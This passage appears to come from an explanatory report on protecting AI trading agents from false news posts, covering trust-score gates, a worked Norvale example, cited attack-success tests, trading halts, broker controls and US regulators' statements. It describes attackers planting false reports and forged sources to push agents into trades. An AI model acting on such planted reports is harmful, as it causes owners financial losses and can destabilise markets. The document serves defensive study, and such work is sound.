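Human approval can bring in knowledge the agent lacks. In 2013, a trader rang a client who could see the White House. But an owner who sees only "sell Norvale: regulatory investigation" knows no more than the agent, so the request should include the original post, the account behind it and what confirmation is missing. Owners may also be asleep, or get so many requests that they approve them out of habit. Asking only about trades above a certain size would reduce both problems.

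Finally, the agent can begin with steps that are easy to reverse. It can postpone a planned purchase, search for a second report or warn its owner. Postponing has a downside, but the agent can still buy later. Selling everything is harder to undo, because the price may have recovered by the time the agent buys back.

The same approach works outside trading. A research agent can describe a claim as unconfirmed and name its source instead of stating it as fact. An alert system that reads about a fire at Norvale's factory can ask someone to phone the site before it tells customers that deliveries have stopped. For some alerts, the drastic action is the reversible one. Evacuating a building for ten minutes does little harm compared with ignoring a real fire. The agent should therefore compare the harm each mistake would cause rather than always choose the smallest action.

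### A $20,000 example

Suppose an agent has $20,000 of buying power and no Norvale shares. An unknown account posts that a larger company is about to buy Norvale, and the rumour pushes the share price from $100 to about $105. Wang and Saxena put the typical rise in a takeover target's shares at 16%, so if the rumour is true, the price will reach $116, a further gain of about 10%. If it is false, the price will return to $100, a loss of about 5%.

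Without a gate, the agent buys $16,000 of shares, roughly what Wang and Saxena's agent bought after each false report of good news. With a gate, the software first gives the report a trust score from 0 to 1:

largest permitted trade = trust score × buying power

Wang and Saxena suggest basing the score on the agent's market data, a table of company names and agreement between sources. A score of 0.1 would permit a first trade of $2,000. If the company then confirmed the takeover, the agent could buy the rest of its $16,000 position. Most of the rise would be over by then, so shares bought after confirmation are assumed to gain only 2%.

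| Trust score | First trade | Result if the report is false | Result if it is true, including later purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | $16,000 | −$800 | +$1,600 |
| 0.5 | $10,000 | −$500 | +$1,120 |
| 0.1 | $2,000 | −$100 | +$480 |
| 0 (wait) | $0 | $0 | +$320 |

At a score of 0.1, the gate saves $700 if the report is false and gives up $1,120 if it is true. Whether that is a good exchange depends on *p*, the probability that the report is true. Let *g* be the gain from buying now if it is true, *l* the loss if it is false, and *r* the gain that remains after confirmation, each as a share of the money invested. The average results are:

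buying now = *p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*

waiting = *p* × *r*

Waiting is better when its average result is higher, which happens when:

*p* < *l* ÷ (*l* + *g* − *r*)

With the numbers above, the threshold is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.10 − 0.02), or about 38%. An agent that thinks the takeover is less likely than that should wait. If waiting gave up only one percentage point of the gain instead of eight, the threshold would be 83%, so waiting would be better for all but the most reliable reports. If nothing remained to gain after confirmation, the threshold would be 33%, the point at which buying immediately breaks even.

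The calculation assumes that every true report is eventually confirmed and no false one is. In April 2025, CNBC and Reuters both repeated the false tariff rumour, so an agent that accepted either as confirmation would have waited and then bought anyway. Allowing for such errors would lower the threshold.

In this example, a partial trade is never the best choice for average profit. Waiting earns more when *p* is below 38%, and the full trade earns more when *p* is above 38%. The argument for a sliding scale is that nobody knows *p* precisely and an attacker will try to raise the agent's estimate. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a forged second source that raised the estimate from 35% to 40% would release the whole $16,000. On the sliding scale, a forgery that raised the trust score by 0.05 would release another $1,000.

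Gates on sales can be costly too. Suppose the agent owns $16,000 of Norvale shares when it reads about an investigation, and the gate lets it sell only $2,000. Wang and Saxena put the typical fall after news of an SEC investigation at 6.5%. If the report is true and the shares fall by that much, the remaining $14,000 of shares will lose $910. An owner who fears large losses more than missed gains might therefore allow larger sales than purchases on the same evidence, although false bad news would then do more damage.

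### The conservative-setting test

Wang and Saxena's comparison of trading modes shows whether cautious instructions have an effect similar to a gate's, though they did not test a gate. They used ten false event reports per stock and ran each one three times. In conservative mode, they instructed the agent to hold unless it was highly confident.

| Stock | Planned action | Aggressive | Medium | Conservative |
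|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Hold | 73% | 63% | 0% |
| Microsoft | Hold | 83% | 40% | 0% |
| Nvidia | Hold | 43% | 33% | 0% |
| Amazon | Buy | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Tesla | Buy | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Average | | 70% | 55% | 28% |

In conservative mode, only the planned purchases remained vulnerable. The rate for Tesla was higher than in aggressive mode, but with only ten reports, the difference could be due to chance.

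The instructions may explain the split. Telling an agent to hold when in doubt protects a plan to hold, but if the agent planned to buy, bad news can create enough doubt to make it abandon the purchase. A gate that measured the change from the agent's original plan would restrict both kinds of mistake. The test also can't show how an outside limit would perform, because the same model read the false report and decided whether it was confident enough to trade.

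In Yan and colleagues' fake-news test, the fixed-procedure agent never put more than 19% of its account into a single holding, while the flexible agent put in as much as 77%. The fixed-procedure agent's account value also fluctuated less than half as much. Its smaller positions may have reduced the fluctuations, but Yan and colleagues tested two whole designs, so other differences between the agents could have contributed.

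In the simulated market of *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, splitting sales into smaller orders didn't prevent a crash once there were 400 agents, so a gate that protects one account reasonably well may not protect a market.

### Comparing defences at the same false-positive rate

Suppose defence A cuts attack success to 20% and blocks 15% of genuine reports, while defence B cuts attack success to 30% and blocks 5%. These figures don't show which is better, because a researcher could relax A until it also blocked 5%. If A's attack success rate then rose to 40%, B would be the better choice for anyone willing to block 5% of genuine reports.

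Wang and Saxena's evaluation rule applies this comparison to every defence. Researchers place each defence in front of the same agent, replay the same attacks and genuine news, and vary the defence's threshold to plot the attack success rate against the false-positive rate. Wang and Saxena provide two reference points. The undefended agent has an attack success rate of 61.7% and a false-positive rate of zero. The aggregator design has an attack success rate of 9.5% and a false-positive rate of about zero on ordinary feeds.

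They add that a text filter would improve on the aggregator if it halved attack success while wrongly blocking no more than 5% of real news. That seems to be a mistake, because half of 61.7% is about 31%, which would make the filter worse than the aggregator on both measures. The claim is right only if the filter halves the aggregator's 9.5% attack success rate, and even then the filter might block more real news than the aggregator does.

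The rule also needs some changes before it can be used to judge gates fairly. It counts any change in the order as a successful attack, so a gate that cut a mistaken purchase from $16,000 to $2,000 would get no credit, although it would prevent seven-eighths of the loss. Wang and Saxena also measure false positives only on ordinary feeds, so a gate that delayed every genuine report of a chief executive's arrest could still have a false positive rate close to 0%.

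A test of gates that pairs true and false reports should also total the dollar losses each gate prevents on the false reports and the dollar gains it gives up on the true ones. Researchers could then compare gates that give up the same amount. This keeps the idea behind the rule but replaces two yes-or-no counts with the dollar cost of each mistake.

### Trading halts

Exchanges can limit the damage after many agents have already acted. Under US rules in force since 2013, all share trading normally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. The false Associated Press post moved the index by about 1%, too little to trigger a halt.

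Individual shares have tighter limits. During regular hours, US exchanges set a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes, typically 5% either side for large companies and 10% for smaller ones. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. In the simulated crash with 400 agents, the price fell by about 9.6%. That would probably have triggered a pause in a large company's shares, but perhaps not in those of a small company like Norvale.

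A trading pause gives people time to check a claim and other traders time to place offers. But AP took up to ten minutes to disclose the 2013 hijacking, so trading could resume before anyone had denied the rumour. An agent whose order went through before the pause would still have sold at a low price. Bitcoin has no market-wide halt.

Exchanges also halt trading in a company's shares when it is about to release important news. These halts are public, so an agent can check them directly. If a post says that an exchange has halted trading in Norvale and the exchange lists no such halt, the agent has good reason to distrust the rest of the post.

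### Brokers' checks and kill switches

A broker can stop an order before it reaches an exchange. The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to US markets to have controls that block orders above preset credit limits and orders that look like errors because of their price, size or repetition. The rule's first enforcement case involved Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in 2012.

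The EU sets more detailed requirements for investment firms that use trading algorithms. These firms must test their systems, monitor trading in real time, and limit the price, value and number of orders. They also need a kill function that immediately cancels all unexecuted orders. Exchanges must be able to pause trading after sharp price moves. The UK kept largely the same rules after leaving the EU.

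These controls mainly catch malfunctions. An agent that sells $16,000 of Norvale shares at the market price because of a false post has sent a normal order within its owner's means. The order checks don't establish whether the news behind the sale was true or where it came from. Ordinary customers who connect their own agents also aren't investment firms, so the duties fall mostly on the broker, which may never see the post.

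Market-abuse laws punish the person who spreads false information to move a price. Wang and Saxena note that regulators already treat manipulation through social media as a form of market manipulation. These laws may deter some attackers, but they don't stop an agent from acting on a post before anyone has identified its author.

Robinhood's separate account for outside agents limits total losses, but it doesn't limit how much of the account's money an agent can risk because of one post. Customers can also disconnect an agent, and Finder, a comparison site, says every platform lets them do this with one tap. But Robinhood warns in its risk disclosures that agents' strategies may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time, according to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026). Disconnecting an agent prevents later trades but can't reverse one that has already gone through.

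### What US legislators and regulators have said

On June 23, 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of the House of Representatives sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions about retail trading agents. They asked whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding, positions and order sizes, or procedures for approving trades. They also asked whether it had assessed the risk that agents could act on manipulated information or social media rumours, and whether similar agents could trade in herds.

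The letter requested answers by July 31. In a personal blog post, *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, elmerdata.ai (2026) reported finding no public reply by August 13. The SEC may have replied privately, and it had no legal duty to meet the deadline.

Atkins had addressed the subject in general terms in May, in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*. He said that errors could spread at alarming speed if many firms adopted the same tools, that firms remain responsible for the results of the tools they deploy, and that the SEC would not dictate which models they use.

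That principle is easy to apply when a broker builds its own agent, but it is less clear who has "deployed" an agent when one company develops it, a customer connects it and a broker carries out its orders. Robinhood's terms place the risk on the customer, but LexBlog argues that such terms don't settle the regulatory questions. These include whether an agent that recommends trades is giving investment advice and, if so, which company counts as the adviser.

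FINRA, which oversees US brokers under the SEC, takes a similar position. Its *GenAI* states that FINRA's existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. It suggests that firms that develop or use agents themselves consider where a person should oversee an agent, how to track its decisions and how to restrict its actions. It also mentions checking whether the firm's cybersecurity programme covers data provenance, meaning evidence of where data came from. FINRA (2026) stated that its description of such agents created no new requirements.

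The CFTC, the US futures regulator, told firms in a December 2024 staff letter that existing requirements cover their use of AI. LexBlog notes that the letter didn't explain how rules against manipulation, which depend on a person's intent, would apply to an autonomous agent.

At a March 2026 roundtable held by the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of US financial regulators, some industry participants asked regulators to update their expectations for human involvement when firms use AI agents, according to FSOC's *AI Roundtable Readout* (2026). Participants also wanted regulators to stay flexible and avoid prescriptive rules. A fixed cap on trades based on unconfirmed posts would be easy to enforce, but it would be the kind of prescriptive rule they opposed.
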